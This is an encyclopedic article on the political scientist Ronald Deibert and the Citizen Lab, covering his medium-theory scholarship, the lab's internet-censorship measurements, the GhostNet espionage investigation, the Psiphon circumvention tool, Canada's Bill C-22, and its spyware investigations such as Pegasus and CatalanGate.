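# Ronald Deibert: political scientist and founder of the Citizen Lab

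## How did Deibert come to study the internet and world politics?

Ronald Deibert (born 1964) is a Canadian political scientist at the University of Toronto and the director of the Citizen Lab, a research group he founded there in 2001. The group investigates how governments and companies use digital networks to censor and spy, above all on civil society, meaning journalists, activists, human rights groups and other organised citizens outside government and business. It first studied internet filtering, the blocking of websites or other online content, usually on a government's orders. It later began studying cyber espionage, spying by breaking into computers, phones or networks, and mercenary spyware, the phone-hacking software that private companies sell to governments.

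Deibert grew up in a working-class family in East Vancouver and was the first in his family to attend university. In *The Troublemaker*, a profile for the University of Toronto's magazine, Mitrovica writes that he wandered between subjects as an undergraduate at the University of British Columbia (UBC), taking courses from physical education to Soviet politics before earning a BA in 1988. A co-worker on the night shift at a grocery store, who had noticed how closely Deibert followed current affairs, gave him the idea of an academic career. He took a master's degree in international relations at Queen's University in Ontario. UBC rejected his first application to its doctoral programme but later admitted him, and he completed his doctorate there in 1995.

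Deibert made the shortlist for a job at the University of California, Berkeley, but went to Toronto in 1996 because Harold Innis and Marshall McLuhan had worked there. He was an associate professor by 2004, and the University of Toronto's *Ronald Deibert* page now lists him as a professor of political science in the international relations group.

### Media as an environment

Innis was an economic historian who first wrote about the fur trade and cod fisheries and, late in life, about clay tablets, papyrus and print. McLuhan, his better-known successor, wrote about television and the "global village". Both are associated with medium theory, the view that the dominant means of communication shapes which ideas and institutions thrive. In this view, the content of messages matters less than what the medium costs, how long it lasts, how far it travels and who can copy it.

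Deibert brought this approach into international relations in his 1995 dissertation, *Hypermedia*. He argued that scholars in that field mostly avoided studying large historical breaks, and that those who did study them looked to economies or weapons for the cause. He wanted to know how changes in communication affect "world order", by which he meant the structure of political authority in a given world at a given time. His question was more about who sets the rules, and over whom, than about how existing states behave towards one another.

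His answer borrows from Darwin. When the climate gets colder, animals that already have thick fur do better, even though the cold didn't give them that fur. Similarly, when the means of communication change, groups and ideas that happen to fit the new conditions spread, while others that fit badly shrink. The new medium does not create a religious movement or a merchant class, which already exist for their own reasons. Nobody has to intend the result, and a group that benefits from a medium early on may suffer from it later.

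Deibert's dissertation became a book, *Parchment, Printing, and Hypermedia* (Deibert, 1997), which divides the effects of a new medium into two kinds. "Distributional changes" are shifts in the relative power of social groups. "Changes to social epistemology" are shifts in how people think, including how they conceive of the self, how they picture space, and which communities they imagine themselves to belong to. *Toward a critical theory of the media in international relations* (MacMillan, 2004), a master's project at Simon Fraser University, gives the most detailed account of the book's argument and the most sustained critique of it.

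The historical half of the book opens with the question of how the medieval Catholic Church dominated western Europe without a significant army. Deibert, following Innis, begins his explanation with writing materials. Papyrus came from a small area in Egypt, and the rise of Islam in the seventh century cut off the supply to the West. Parchment, made from animal skins, could come from any farming region, and its users were Christian monks. Old texts had to be recopied by hand, and the monks who did this favoured Christian works over pagan ones. Few people outside the Church could read, and the texts were in Latin. Political authority at the time consisted of overlapping claims held together by personal oaths.

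Printing broke the Church's hold on the written word. The Church had silenced earlier dissidents, but the Protestants could use the press to reach a mass audience in local languages, with pamphlets that were cheap and easy to hide. Print also helped scientific humanists, who catalogued the natural world, and the urban merchants and royal bureaucracies that relied on contracts and standard documents. Deibert argued that it also encouraged people to think of themselves as separate individuals, of territory as having sharp linear boundaries, and of fellow readers of their own language as a nation. By the end of the process, Europe had sovereign states, each with exclusive authority inside its borders.

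The details support the claim that media select among forces and do not create them. In the notes to *Typographica* (1996), his article on the same transition, Deibert drew on the historian M. T. Clanchy, who found that bureaucracy was already spreading literacy in twelfth- and thirteenth-century England. The demand for documents came before the press and may have helped to bring it about. The Church was at first enthusiastic about printing. The first dated item from Gutenberg's workshop was an indulgence, a Church grant of relief from punishment for sin, and Rome did not see a need for an index of banned books until later.

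The second case is about what was then the present, the mid-1990s. Deibert used the term "hypermedia" for the linked digital, electronic and telecommunications environment that includes the internet. He traced its roots to the electric media of the nineteenth century. Military funding drove research after the Second World War, and corporations increasingly took over from the late 1960s. Digital coding, cheaper computing and fibre optics then merged previously separate technologies into a single network.

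Deibert expected this environment to suit three kinds of actor. Firms could spread production across many countries, and finance could move across borders almost freely. Activists could organise transnational networks that no single state controlled. Open, liberal states would cope better than closed ones with a constant flow of information. He also expected national identity to give way to smaller communities of shared interest, which he called "nichelism". He did not think the state would disappear, because someone had to enforce contracts and keep a monopoly on force. But it would share authority with firms, networks and other bodies, in an arrangement closer to that of the Middle Ages than to the modern system of countries with clear borders.

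### Objections and predictions

Critics usually accuse medium theory of technological determinism, the belief that technology by itself drives social change. In *Who's Afraid of Technological Determinism?*, Potts traces the charge chiefly to critics on the left, who prefer to study how society shapes technology. Deibert thought the charge was fair against much of earlier medium theory, and he used the Darwinian analogy to avoid it. He described a medium as a "passive, structural feature" of the landscape in which people act.

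Deibert was more protective of Innis. *Harold Innis and the Empire of Speed* (Deibert, 1999) reads the notoriously cryptic economist as interested in how accidents shape history. For example, French ships sailed to Canada full of goods to trade for furs, which left little room for settlers. British timber ships carried little on the way out, so they had room for emigrants. The two trades therefore led to different patterns of settlement, which no law of history could have predicted. Hanke (2008), reviewing a collection in which Deibert returned to the subject, also describes his chapter as an attempt to clear Innis of determinism.

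One objection to Deibert's theory is that China and Korea also had printing, but it did not bring them capitalism or modernity. Deibert replied in *Typographica* that this does not falsify medium theory "in any way", because the same medium should have different effects in different societies, though he allowed that the move from speech to writing has had some similar effects everywhere. The reply is consistent with his emphasis on contingency, but it is hard to see what evidence could then count against the theory. If it fits both the rise of the territorial state alongside print in Europe and the absence of anything similar in East Asia, it is better at making sense of the past than at forecasting. Deibert might not have minded, since he rejected the search for laws in history and, on MacMillan's reading, thought that scholars should judge theories more by their usefulness than by their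 accuracy.

MacMillan argues instead that Deibert, in avoiding determinism, gave media too small a role in creating inequality. In Deibert's theory, groups exist before a medium arrives and then merely prosper or decline in it. MacMillan objects that this makes inequality a side effect and cannot explain how a medium builds domination into society. Deibert, for example, treats the medieval Church as an institution that did well out of parchment. MacMillan replies that a medium that takes long training to produce and read already implies a small educated class with a monopoly on knowledge, so the medieval Church is hardly thinkable without such a medium. MacMillan also complains that the book has little on workers under print capitalism or on the losers in the hypermedia world.

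This criticism has some merit, but it fits only half of the book. The chapters on social epistemology are about how media change people's sense of who they are, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that Deibert treated social actors as fully formed before the medium arrives. MacMillan's remedy, which places power relations inside the medium, also brings back some of the determinism that Deibert was trying to remove. MacMillan searched one university library's databases in 2004 and found no earlier reviews of Deibert's work. That does not prove there were none, but the fullest critique on record was written by a student seven years after the book was published.

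Deibert's predictions were partly right. Transnational firms did gain power, and activists did organise across borders. He studied an early example of such activism, the online campaign against the Multilateral Agreement on Investment, a proposed treaty on the rights of foreign investors. People do gather online around shared interests, much as he expected, but nationalism has hardly faded as a result. He also expected future conflicts to run within and across states more than between them. Civil wars and terrorism fit that forecast, but Russia's wars against Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine do not. The Citizen Lab's *Publications* page lists a 2012 article he co-wrote on the online side of the Georgia war.

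Deibert's worst prediction was about surveillance. In 1997 he largely set aside the fear that hypermedia would strengthen state surveillance, because he thought no central authority could easily supervise such a dispersed network. A few years later he still thought China's restrictions on the internet would prove counterproductive. But by 2003, in an article called "Black Code", he was warning that censorship and surveillance were spreading and that states had begun to militarise cyberspace. He put his hopes in an alliance of activists and engineers who were building tools for privacy and free expression.

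Open societies have not been immune either. In The Record's interview *The Citizen Lab's director dissects spyware and the 'proliferating' market for it*, Deibert named Spain, Greece, Hungary, Poland and Italy as places where spyware abuse had come to light. He misjudged who would fit the new environment best, but the mechanism in his 1997 book can easily account for this, since security agencies are also a social force that a new environment may favour. Private companies that sell espionage to governments even look like a case of the blurred authority he described.

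### What satellites suggested

While working on his dissertation, Deibert also wrote studies of satellite monitoring for Canada's foreign ministry. The Citizen Lab's list of his publications has two reports for the ministry's arms control and disarmament division. A 1993 report covered the use of satellite reconnaissance to verify the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention and a ban on nuclear tests. A 1994 report reappraised the International Satellite Monitoring Agency, which France proposed to the United Nations in 1978 but governments never set up.

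Both reports concern the old problem of verifying arms control agreements. A state that gives up a weapon wants to know that the others have done the same, but during the Cold War only a few powers had satellites good enough to check. Other states had to trust what those powers chose to share. With commercial satellites, a government without a space programme could buy images and check for itself.

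Deibert told The Record that the lasting impression on him was "less about the nuclear part" than about the technical infrastructure, a sensing system that covered the whole planet and could produce scientific evidence of whether governments were cheating. About eight or nine years later, when he had the chance to propose what became the Citizen Lab, he had in mind a similar system that would monitor the internet instead of the Earth's surface. Researchers could probe servers and measure network traffic from outside to document what governments and companies were doing without asking them.

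Deibert gave this account long afterwards, and such recollections tend to grow neater with time. But the dates fit, and he moved between the two subjects in his publications. In 1998 he wrote a report on internet security for the Canadian Centre for Foreign Policy Development, and in 2003 he published both a chapter on the politics of monitoring the Earth from space and an article on "network intelligence".

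The analogy is also loose because an arms inspector checks a government's conduct against a treaty. Human rights agreements protected free expression in general terms, but governments that blocked websites in 2001 had seldom signed anything specific about filtering. Deibert's standard was the public interest. He believed people ought to know what governments and companies were doing to the networks they used, whether or not any rule forbade it.

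## How did the Citizen Lab and its early partner projects begin?

Deibert took the idea of monitoring governments by technical means from arms control, but a student showed him how to do it on the internet. In a 2026 interview with iMEdD, a Greek journalism organisation, he recalled an unconventional paper the student wrote around 2000. The student had connected to proxy servers in China, computers that fetch web pages on a user's behalf. This showed the student roughly the web that people in China saw, which the student compared with the web seen from Toronto. Deibert then wrote a proposal for an interdisciplinary lab to do this kind of work.

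The Ford Foundation, an American non-profit, offered Deibert $250,000 for research on information technology and international security. According to Mitrovica, this grant made the Citizen Lab possible in 2001. The Munk Centre for International Studies at the University of Toronto hosted the lab. By 2015, the centre had become the Munk School of Global Affairs (U of T News, 2015).

Deibert told iMEdD that his proposal already contained the phrase "counterintelligence for civil society", meaning detecting and exposing spying on people who have no security service of their own, though he did not expect the lab to end up doing that. *From a Toronto basement, Citizen Lab fights tyranny online* (Broverman, 2010) describes a similar mission of studying information warfare and documenting censorship and surveillance. Intelligence agencies combine technical collection with human sources, and Deibert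 wanted to use the same combination to watch those conducting surveillance. He could not do this alone as a political scientist, so he recruited programmers and analysts, many of them from his own politics course.

### The OpenNet Initiative

In the early 2000s, advocacy groups accused a handful of governments of blocking websites but had little evidence. The OpenNet Initiative set out to collect it. Its founding partners were the Citizen Lab, the Berkman Center for Internet & Society at Harvard Law School and a research group at the University of Cambridge. The Oxford Internet Institute joined later. Deibert, John Palfrey, Jonathan Zittrain and Rafal Rohozinski led the project. Rohozinski ran the Cambridge group and later brought in his own firm, the SecDev Group.

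Sources give either 2002 or 2003 as the starting date, and the project's first book, *Access Denied* (Deibert, Palfrey and colleagues, 2008), supports both. Its preface puts the partners' decision to work together about five years back, and its foreword puts the start of systematic research four years back. The earlier date probably marks the planning.

The researchers tested each country for internet censorship using two lists of websites. The global list, which was mostly in English and the same for every country, covered subjects that are often censored, such as human rights, opposition parties, gambling and pornography. The local list covered the country's own controversies and included sites that people there had reported as blocked. Someone inside the country ran software that requested every site on both lists, where possible through several internet providers and over days or weeks.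 The team made the same requests from Canada, where the sites weren't blocked, and investigated when a page loaded there but not in the country being tested.

It was hard to tell why a page had failed to load, because connections also fail by accident and some governments hide their censorship. Saudi Arabia told users that it had blocked the page and how to appeal, but Tunisia showed a fake browser error message in French, and Uzbekistan redirected users to Microsoft's search engine. Repeating requests helped rule out a slow connection, and the data returned often revealed censorship, for instance through a false IP address for the site. Nart Villeneuve, a researcher at the Citizen Lab, had worked out ways to probe foreign networks remotely, and the project based its technical method on them. He and Michelle Levesque developed the early testing tools.

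Running the software could be dangerous. Deibert told Broverman that doing so in a Burmese internet café was "life-threatening research", and that he and his developer often did not know the testers' names, so that neither could reveal them. Secret police in Uzbekistan questioned one associate as she left an internet café. Palfrey wrote in the preface to *Access Denied* that members of the team in the former Soviet Union had been harassed and arrested, and that one had died "under questionable circumstances".

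The tests for the book took place in 2006 and covered 40 countries, more than 120 internet providers and thousands of websites. The book's table lists 24 countries with evidence of internet filtering and two, Belarus and Kazakhstan, where the team only suspected it. The headline result of 26 countries includes both groups. The editors' introduction gives a higher figure, more than three dozen states, which the tests alone do not support.

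Villeneuve and Robert Faris of Harvard, who wrote the chapter on the results, measured how many subjects a country blocked and how thoroughly it blocked them. China, Iran and Saudi Arabia scored high on both. South Korea blocked very little except North Korean sites, which it blocked almost completely, and Singapore blocked only a handful of pornographic sites. Sites in local languages were about twice as likely to be inaccessible as sites in English or other international languages. This suggests governments worried more about what their own citizens were writing than about the foreign press.

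Most countries that started filtering the internet went on to block more than one subject. Vietnam justified its system as protection against pornography, but it blocked little pornography and a great deal of political opposition. Filters also blocked many sites unintentionally. When Pakistan blocked a site about Balochistan, a province with a separatist movement, it blocked the server's IP address, which made more than 52,000 other sites on that server unreachable. American companies made some of the filtering software, including SmartFilter, which Saudi Arabia, Tunisia, Sudan, Oman and the United Arab Emirates used.

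These results are good evidence that filtering existed where the team found it, but weaker evidence of how much of the web was blocked. The researchers chose sites they thought censors would block, so the percentages apply only to their lists. They left out North Korea and Cuba because they could not protect testers there, and western Europe and North America because others had already studied filtering there. In Russia they tested only Moscow providers and found no filtering.

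The Russian result points to a limit of the method, which can only detect pages that load in one place but not in another. If attackers flood an opposition site with traffic until it crashes, it fails in Toronto as well, and the comparison shows no difference. *Access Controlled* (2010) covered controls of this kind. The Citizen Lab's *Books* page calls firewalls the first generation of internet controls and lists the newer ones covered in the volume, including targeted viruses, floods of traffic, surveillance, and legal takedown notices. The book focused mainly on eastern and western Europe. *Access Contested* (2011) focused on Asia and gave more attention to the people who resisted controls, and to the arguments over security and ethnic identity behind them.

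Deibert co-edited all three volumes with Palfrey, Rohozinski and Zittrain. He and Rohozinski also wrote the first volume's chapter on what filtering meant for activists.

The partners closed the project in December 2014, after about a decade. In their announcement, they said that they were already pursuing the research separately, jointly and with new partners, and that the subject now needed new tools and methods. They did not mention a quarrel or a shortage of money. Their explanation is plausible, because the controls described in the later volumes had moved far from what the original test could measure.

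### GhostNet

Deibert and Rohozinski founded the Information Warfare Monitor in 2003 to study conflict and espionage online. It was a joint venture between the Citizen Lab and the SecDev Group, which Rohozinski ran from Ottawa. Its *Tracking GhostNet* (2009) brought the lab worldwide attention.

The investigation ran from June 2008 to March 2009 and began with Tibetan exiles, who suspected that someone was reading their confidential documents. Greg Walton, who had worked with the Tibetan community for years, led the fieldwork in Dharamsala, the Indian town where the Dalai Lama and the Tibetan government-in-exile have their offices. The team installed a program that records everything a computer sends and receives. In September 2008, the program showed that a machine in the Dalai Lama's private office was communicating with servers in China. The investigators watched the machine upload a file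 with thousands of email addresses and another on the negotiating position of the Dalai Lama's envoy. They found more infections at the government-in-exile, at Tibetan offices in London and New York, and at a Tibetan activist group called Drewla.

Villeneuve led the second phase, which took place in Toronto. The researchers found the attackers' unsecured control pages by guessing file names and locations on the servers that the infected machines had contacted. The pages listed every infected computer that had connected, and they had a menu for sending it commands. The team monitored the pages for two weeks. It also deliberately infected one of its own computers and watched someone take control of it through internet accounts on Hainan, an island in southern China.

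The lists contained 1,295 infected computers in 103 countries. The team classed 397 of them, about 31 per cent, as high-value targets, including machines at foreign ministries, embassies, news organisations and a NATO headquarters. The investigators had high confidence in an identification when internet registration records confirmed who owned the address, and low confidence when they had only the computer's name, which its owner can choose freely. They had low confidence in the identification of the 74 machines listed under PetroVietnam, the state oil company.

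Most of the technology was ordinary. A target received an email with a Word document attached, which seemed to come from a known contact such as a Free Tibet campaign. Opening the document installed malicious software in the background. Only 11 of 34 antivirus programs detected one such file. The attackers could then install gh0st RAT, a free program that let them search files, record keystrokes, and switch on the camera and microphone.

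The investigators wrote that the circumstantial evidence pointed most strongly to the Chinese state, because the targets matched its interests and Hainan has a signals intelligence base. But they also set out other explanations: criminals stealing information to sell, patriotic hackers acting on their own, infections spreading by chance between people who wrote to one another, or another country using Chinese machines as cover.

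The caution was justified because the lists showed which machines the attackers controlled but not what they had taken, apart from basic system information and file names. The theft that the team had watched in Dharamsala did not show this either, because those documents went to a server belonging to a different family of malicious software. The investigators also heard second-hand that Chinese officers had detained a young woman from Drewla on her way home to Tibet and shown her transcripts of years of her online chats. The story suggests that Chinese security services were reading Tibetan messages, but the investigators could not connect it to GhostNet.

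China denied any involvement, and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (formerly the Berkman Center) notes that nobody found a conclusive link to the Chinese government. *The New Freedom Fighters*, Mitrovica's 2009 article for the same university magazine, reports that Beijing dismissed the accusations as "rumours" and "lies". According to Deibert, Chinese consular officials also berated two senior people from the Munk Centre over lunch.

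Deibert directed the work with Rohozinski and was one of five people who drafted the report. Walton and Villeneuve made most of the discoveries. The team blacked out parts of the first version until the authorities could warn the victims, according to the Citizen Lab's *Tracking GhostNet* announcement, which Deibert posted on his own site.

*Shadows in the Cloud*, a follow-up in 2010, described another espionage network, which had broken into computers in India, at the United Nations and again at the Dalai Lama's offices. This time the researchers recovered many of the stolen documents, some of them classified. The Information Warfare Monitor closed in January 2012.

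### Psiphon

While some of its researchers were measuring censorship, the Citizen Lab was building Psiphon, a circumvention tool that lets people reach blocked websites, which it released in 2006. The first version relied on personal contacts. Someone in an uncensored country installed it on a home computer, created a username and password, and gave them to a friend or relative in a censored one. That person logged in over an encrypted connection and requested a page, and the home computer fetched it and sent it back. The censor could see traffic to an ordinary household abroad but not which site the person was reading. This version was hard to block because there was no public list of addresses, but it didn't help people who had no one they trusted abroad.

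Psiphon became a private company in 2008. Mitrovica writes that Deibert "and his partners" set it up and credits the original idea to the lab as a whole. Rohozinski had a post at the company, and Villeneuve was its chief technology officer while holding a fellowship at the Citizen Lab. The service was free for users. Broadcasters such as the BBC paid the company to get their sites past the filters, and part of the profits went back into research. The company now ran the proxies itself and replaced any that a government blocked.

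The largest early test came in Iran, after the disputed presidential election of 12 June 2009. The government blocked opposition sites, YouTube and Twitter. Deibert, who was in Malaysia, organised engineers in Canada and Britain and contacts in Tehran to set up entry points through which Iranians could reach banned sites. James Tay, a research associate at the lab, sent out links over Twitter. The BBC was already testing Psiphon as a way to deliver its Persian service.

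By Deibert's count, more than 18,000 Iranians signed up at the height of the crisis. Mitrovica thinks some of the protest videos that reached YouTube probably went through the service, but there is no direct evidence. Iranian officials reprimanded Canada's envoy over access to Twitter and Facebook, and Deibert assumed his group was the cause. The service did not make its users anonymous, and Broverman writes that the developers warned them about this.

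Murtaza Haider, a Toronto graduate, objected to this work in a letter to the magazine. He regretted President Ahmadinejad's re-election but pointed out that many conservative Iranians did not use Twitter or resemble the young protesters in Mitrovica's article. He did not want Iranians to become "(Citizen) lab rats" for the West. His complaint has some weight because the sites that Deibert's group and its partners made available included Voice of America and Radio Farda, which the US government funds, as well as Human Rights Watch and an Iranian news site.

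The wider objection is that a university lab takes a side when it both studies censorship and helps people evade it. Deibert does not claim to be neutral about censorship. He described himself to Mitrovica as "a classic liberal" who dislikes having the power of the state over him, and the introduction to *Access Denied* acknowledges that its contributors tend to favour the free flow of information. He also told Broverman that the lab broke no Canadian laws but broke the law "in just about every other country".

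Deibert responded to the charge of bias when he spoke to iMEdD about the lab's later work on spyware. He said its members are academics who study human rights violations with systematic, peer-reviewed methods. I find this answer convincing for the filtering tests.

 

A tester's politics don't affect whether a Tunisian provider blocks a page, and other researchers can repeat the requests. This defence is weaker for Psiphon, which was an intervention rather than a measurement. The lab was also financially tied to the Psiphon company, which had customers because governments filtered the internet. The company's profits helped to pay for the lab, and its chief technology officer had designed much of the method for detecting filtering. There is no sign that these ties distorted any result, and the GhostNet report disclosed them, but a sceptical reader would be right to want to know about them.

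Deibert defends the evasion itself on moral grounds. He told Mitrovica that people would still be living in the Middle Ages if nobody took risks. He also acknowledged that those who suffer are usually the brave people in the street, not those in "air-conditioned offices in Toronto". The lab published a guide in several languages to the dangers of evasion tools.

### Bill C-22

In 2010, Deibert told Broverman that he was less worried about Canada than about other countries because its government was largely accountable. Parliament had recently considered two bills on "lawful access", the power of police and intelligence agencies to obtain private communications and data. Psiphon may now have to leave Canada because of a later bill of the same kind.

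Psiphon has 20 million monthly users in countries such as Iran, Myanmar, Russia and China, according to Mackay (2026) in *Toronto-Based VPN Provider Plans to Quit Canada Over Lawful-Access Bill*, a Citizen Lab summary of a newspaper report. The company plans to leave Canada if Bill C-22 passes in its current form. The bill would require electronic service providers to secretly change their systems so that police and the Canadian Security Intelligence Service could monitor users. Psiphon believes this would force it to weaken the features that protect its users. Deibert said the bill would make it impossible for many privacy tools to operate in Canada.

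The government disagrees. According to anoni.net's *Senate committee review of Canada's Bill C-22* (2026), officials argued in May that the bill does not require backdoors and that providers may decline any demand that would introduce a "systemic vulnerability".

The House of Commons passed the bill on 18 June 2026, after a day in which members had at most 30 minutes to go through its clauses in committee (Parliament Audit, *In a Single Day, the Lawful Access Bill Cleared Committee, Report Stage*, 2026). A Senate committee then made 11 amendments. In *Doubling Down on Metadata*, Geist (2026) welcomed a tighter definition of systemic vulnerability and a new rule that obligations on providers must be necessary and proportionate, but he objected that the committee had kept the requirement to retain metadata, the records of who communicated with whom and when.

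The full Senate passed the amended bill on 3 December by 58 votes to 6. Geist (2026) reports in *I Obviously Believe It Can* that senators first rejected, by 49 to 13, a proposal to stop the government from compelling providers to decrypt information or weaken encryption. The bill has gone back to the House of Commons, which must decide whether to accept the changes. The government opposes the rule on necessity and proportionality. As of 5 December 2026, the bill was not yet law and Psiphon was still a Canadian company.

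## What has the Citizen Lab investigated under Deibert, and how reliable is its work?

When the Citizen Lab exposed GhostNet in 2009, Deibert thought of digital espionage as something governments did in-house. In The Record's *Spyware and ‘a world of Bond villains’*, a 2022 interview, he said he realized there was a big market for commercial spyware only a couple of years later, when the lab began to study it.

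Deibert gave Ethiopia as an example. In 2017, Ethiopian journalists living in the United States contacted the lab about suspicious emails. The lab found that the Ethiopian government was spying on them with software from Cyberbit, an Israeli company, and had broken into the devices of more than 20 people around the world. Ethiopia was one of the world's poorest countries, and less than a quarter of its population was online, but Deibert argued that it could now buy what amounted to its own national security agency.

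The lab also spent about a year investigating Dark Basin, its name for a hacking campaign run for private clients. The targets were politicians, lawyers and campaigners on issues including climate change and net neutrality. The campaign was so large that the researchers wondered whether Russia or China was behind it, but they traced it to BellTroX, a small hack-for-hire firm in Delhi. An Israeli private investigator later pleaded guilty in a US court to conspiracy to commit computer hacking. When Deibert gave the interview, he still did not know who the ultimate clients were.

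Much of the lab's later work concerns Pegasus, spyware sold by the Israeli company NSO Group. Pegasus gives the customer access to everything on a phone, including messages and photos, and can switch on the camera and microphone. The lab's first report on Pegasus, in 2016, was about Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights activist whom the United Arab Emirates had probably targeted. The Citizen Lab and the SHARE Foundation later found with high confidence that someone had used Pegasus in 2026 to hack Vladan Đokić, the rector of the University of Belgrade and a supporter of Serbia's student movement.

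### Who does the work, and who pays

According to the Citizen Lab's *Bio* page on Deibert, he has overseen more than 180 reports as principal investigator (the academic responsible for a research project) and contributed to them as an author. The lab's *Who We Are* page gives the same figure for its entire output, so his name is on nearly all of its reports. This reflects his responsibility for the work and is weak evidence of who did it.

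*The Kingdom Came to Canada* (Marczak, Scott-Railton and colleagues, 2018) and *CatalanGate* (Scott-Railton, Campo and colleagues, 2022) both list Deibert as the last author, the usual place for the head of a laboratory. Bill Marczak developed many of the lab's methods for finding spyware servers, and John Scott-Railton is a senior researcher who often speaks publicly about its cases. Deibert answers for the lab to parliaments and critics. He also acknowledges how much depends on people outside it. He told iMEdD that in Greece's spyware scandal the lab was "a marginal player" and that Greek journalists had done the real work.

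The Ford Foundation, whose grant to Deibert started the lab, still supports it. The lab names the MacArthur Foundation and the Open Society Foundations as other current funders. Its list of past and present supporters, which doesn't include amounts, also has the Oak Foundation, the Sigrid Rausing Trust, the Psiphon company and two Canadian public bodies, the International Development Research Centre and the Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council. Cisco, VirusTotal and HYAS have donated investigative tools. The lab describes itself as independent of government and corporate interests. Its conclusions may well be independent, but some of its money and tools come from governments and companies.

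### Servers and phone logs

The lab has two main ways of finding spyware. The first is to look for the spyware company's servers. A hacked phone sends the data it collects to the customer through a chain of these servers, which is meant to hide where the data ends up. The servers often respond in a distinctive way when another computer contacts them. Once the researchers know the pattern, they can scan the internet for matching servers and sometimes work out which governments are customers.

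They used similar network tests in the case of the Egyptian politician Ahmed Eltantawy. Something in Egypt was redirecting his web requests to a site that put spyware on his phone. The researchers sent test traffic along the same route and traced the redirection to a device from the network equipment company Sandvine.

The second way starts from the victim. Apple, WhatsApp and Google now warn users they believe spyware has targeted, a practice Deibert says the lab encouraged. Someone who gets a warning, or is just worried, can give the lab a log from their phone, much like the report a phone sends to Apple when an app crashes. The researchers compare it with traces they associate with particular spyware and look for anything unusual. A match can date a hack to the minute, so they can ask the victim who they were meeting then. They also ask which colleagues might be targets and check those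 phones too.

After a positive result, the victim decides whether the lab may publish the case. Deibert says there are "many, many" cases that it has not published. The public record therefore covers only people who came to the lab's attention, had a phone that still held evidence and agreed to be named or described. It can show that a government abused spyware, but not how common the abuse is.

Deibert told The Record that the lab's view is "partial, it's never comprehensive". Spyware companies keep changing their methods and can make an infection delete itself. He also assumes that agencies such as the US National Security Agency have tools the lab might never detect. So a clean result from the lab is much weaker evidence than a positive one.

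The positive results raise a different problem, because outsiders cannot fully repeat a spyware test without the lab's list of the traces it looks for or a list of their own. The lab keeps some of these traces secret so that spyware companies cannot remove them. The OpenNet Initiative's tests were easier to repeat, since anyone could request the same blocked websites.

Some outsiders have their own evidence for the lab's findings. Amnesty International's technologists examined leaked internal files from Intellexa, the group of companies behind the spyware Predator, and judged them genuine. Amnesty's *To Catch a Predator* (2025) reports that the files confirmed earlier research on Predator by the Citizen Lab, Google and the security company Recorded Future. This confirmation is unusually good because the files came from the spyware maker, not from another research group with similar methods.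 According to a 2024 post by Scott-Railton, reproduced by Business2Community, Poland's national prosecutor's office confirmed the lab's finding that Pegasus had been used against the politician Krzysztof Brejza.

### Omar Abdulaziz and Jamal Khashoggi

The lab's best-known case began with a scan of the internet. In 2018, the researchers found 1,091 Pegasus servers and sorted them into 36 groups, each of which they took to be run by a separate operator. To find infected phones, they used the fact that a phone has to look up a server's address before contacting it by name, and that the internet provider stores the answer for a while. They checked whether providers had recently stored the address of a Pegasus server, and found signs of infections at 120 providers in 45 countries.

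One infected device was in Quebec. It appeared to move between a home internet provider and a network used by universities, in the evenings and during the summer. The operator, which the lab called KINGDOM, had already targeted a Saudi dissident in London and an Amnesty staff member, so the researchers asked around among Saudis in Quebec for someone whose routine fitted. They found Omar Abdulaziz, a student who had received asylum in Canada and made a popular satirical YouTube show about the Saudi government. On two days, the device's movements matched the times he went to an evening activity on campus and came home.

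Abdulaziz then let the lab's researchers look at his phone. He had ordered something from Amazon one morning that summer, and later that day he received a text message that seemed to be a delivery notice from DHL. The link in it led to a website the lab already knew as a source of Pegasus infections.

The Citizen Lab concluded with high confidence that Pegasus had infected Abdulaziz's phone and that the operator was linked to Saudi Arabia. It acknowledged that it could not prove he had clicked on the Pegasus link sent to him and had no forensic data from the phone to prove an infection. The conclusion is an inference, but a strong one. The researchers picked out Abdulaziz from his movements before they saw the message containing the link, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if the wrong man also had one on his phone. For the lab to be wrong, someone else of interest to Saudi Arabia would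 have had to use the same two networks at the same times.

The report came out on 1 October 2018. The next day, Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in the Saudi consulate in Istanbul. Deibert learned that Khashoggi and Abdulaziz were friends only when Abdulaziz wrote to him that he was very afraid and that Khashoggi had gone missing. The two friends had been in touch for months and were planning pro-democracy projects together. Anyone listening in on Abdulaziz's phone could have learned of those plans.

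The lab and Amnesty later found that many people around Khashoggi had been hacked. Deibert says they included Khashoggi's wife and fiancée, and that the Saudi operator also hacked Ben Hubbard, a *New York Times* reporter who covered the case. But nobody outside the Turkish authorities seems to know what was on Khashoggi's own devices, because his fiancée gave them to Turkish intelligence. Deibert thinks the surveillance would have helped the Saudis follow Khashoggi's plans and contacts, but he says "we just don't know" whether it prompted the decision to kill him. NSO has denied that its technology had anything to do with the murder.

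Deibert later told Canadian MPs that the case was one of a growing number in which foreign governments hack refugees and immigrants in Canada, according to testimony on openparliament.ca.

### The Catalan report and its critics

In April 2022, the lab reported that Pegasus or Candiru, a rival Israeli company's spyware, had been used against 65 people connected with the Catalan independence movement. They included members of the European Parliament, Catalan presidents, lawyers and activists. In some cases the attackers had also infected the devices of family members. The Citizen Lab wrote that "strong circumstantial evidence suggests a nexus with Spanish authorities", but it did not conclusively blame anyone. Scott-Railton was a little more direct in VilaWeb's *Citizen Lab sees solid evidence linking Spain to the Catalangate* (2022), pointing to "one or more entities in the Spanish government".

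Within weeks, Spain announced that spyware had also infected the phones of its prime minister and defence minister, and the government dismissed the head of its intelligence agency, the CNI. Deibert attributed the dismissal to his lab's report, though the breach of the ministers' phones must have mattered too. Shortly before her dismissal, the CNI chief told a closed parliamentary committee that the agency had spied on 18 independence supporters with a judge's approval, according to politicians who were present. This supports the lab's suspicion of Spain in some of the 65 cases but leaves most unexplained. The government has since maintained that all its surveillance was lawful.

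The most detailed criticism comes from the Spanish political scientist Olivas Osuna. In *The Pegasus spyware scandal* (2023), he argues that nobody independently validated the report, that the lab was not transparent about its work, and that it showed "an abnormal confidence" in its methods by denying that they could produce false positives. He also alleges a conflict of interest because the lab entrusted fieldwork to a political activist with no previous experience, referring to Elies Campo, the report's second author.

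Amnesty examined a selection of the Pegasus cases and independently confirmed that the lab's forensic method was sound, which answers the claim that there was no outside check. But Amnesty did not examine all 65 cases, and the lab chose which ones to share.

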